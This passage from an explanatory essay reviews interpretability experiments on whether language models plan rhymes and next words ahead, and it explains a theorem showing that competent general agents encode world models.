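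Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the target view's prediction. When the researchers replaced one representation of an outcome with another, the model changed the words leading up to it. The published examples also show the model writing towards a target word even when it didn't serve its purpose, which is presumably to make a rhyme. When the researchers added the representation of "green" after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green", so the couplet no longer rhymed.

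Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their second model may have missed planned words in the rest, or Claude may sometimes improvise.

### Looking for the same mechanism in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it. Several groups have looked for similar planning in open models instead.

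*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce words that prepare for the later word. A model that represents "Austin" early in "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet the first condition, but it probably doesn't meet the second, because it would have written "is" anyway.

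Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually chose correctly. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, the model did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they made the features five times stronger in sentences where the model had failed, it did much better.

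In a similar task, some smaller models computed the right number but didn't use it to choose the words before it, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". On the target view, a stored description of an outcome isn't yet a working goal, which is why Minsky and Yudkowsky both required the description to affect what the system does.

The "accountant" result favours the target view, though the model plans only about one word ahead. The couplet results were weaker. Given 985 first lines, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't find that the models worked backwards from the rhyme to compose the line. This fits improvising with a rhyme in mind better than it fits planning.

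*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models once the models are large enough. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, that is compatible with planning but doesn't establish it. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a test for backward planning that doesn't require identifying features. The test takes a finished second line, removes its last word and the first line, and has the model complete it. If the model still produces a word that rhymes with the missing first line, the earlier words in the second line must have been leading to that rhyme.

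*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the clearest failure to find the mechanism, in tests of four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme changed the rhyme when it was added just before the rhyming word, but not when it was added at the line break. When Jacopin added the feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the line began with the new word in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

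Jacopin also replaced all the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. That test doesn't depend on finding the right features, so it is stronger evidence that these models don't store a plan at the line break.

Jacopin says the result limits where the original finding applies but does not refute it. The models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method for finding features favoured those that directly promote a word. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger than any of the open models in these studies, so the failures provide little evidence about them. It is still unclear how often even Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, but the evidence shows that a language model can rhyme without writing towards a chosen word.

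### What competence at many goals implies

The experiments examine particular systems, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals contains a world model.

In line with the target view, they define a simple goal as a set of acceptable states or actions with a time limit, which can be "now", "next" or "eventually". A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of goals in the list. A composite goal is a choice of sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can.

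The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. It counts as competent up to depth *n*, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible agent}).$$

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent sees everything. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. The vault problem fails this last condition because the robot can never put down the key or lock the door. It would meet the condition if the robot could do both.

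Under these conditions, an observer can work out what each action does just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. Suppose a robot has a key that turns only some of the time. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals: turning the key at least *k* times in 100 attempts, or turning it fewer than *k* times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the first goal to the second when *k* reaches about 90, the key must work about 90% of the time.

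Richens and his co-authors prove that if an outcome's true probability is *P*, the observer's estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 when *n* is 11 and about 0.045 when *n* is 101. An agent that can handle longer sequences of goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can choose perfectly without their choices revealing any of the probabilities.

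A version of the method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, which improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

This counts against the idea that a generally capable agent could rely on habits alone, with no information about what its actions do. But an agent can have a world model without searching for a way to reach a target. The model predicts what would happen if the robot turned the key, and something else has to use that prediction to choose an action. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it.

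Suppose a huge table lists the best action for every goal and every history up to some length. An observer could query the table in the same way and recover the probabilities, although each answer comes only from a lookup.

The theorem also can't show that an agent has formed a goal of its own, because the observer supplies every goal. It requires the agent to change its behaviour appropriately when only the goal changes, as the target view predicts. Both a searching planner and a table with a separate entry for each goal can do this, so the theorem is compatible with both views. To tell the planner from the table, a researcher would have to examine the agent's internals, as the Sokoban and rhyme experiments do.
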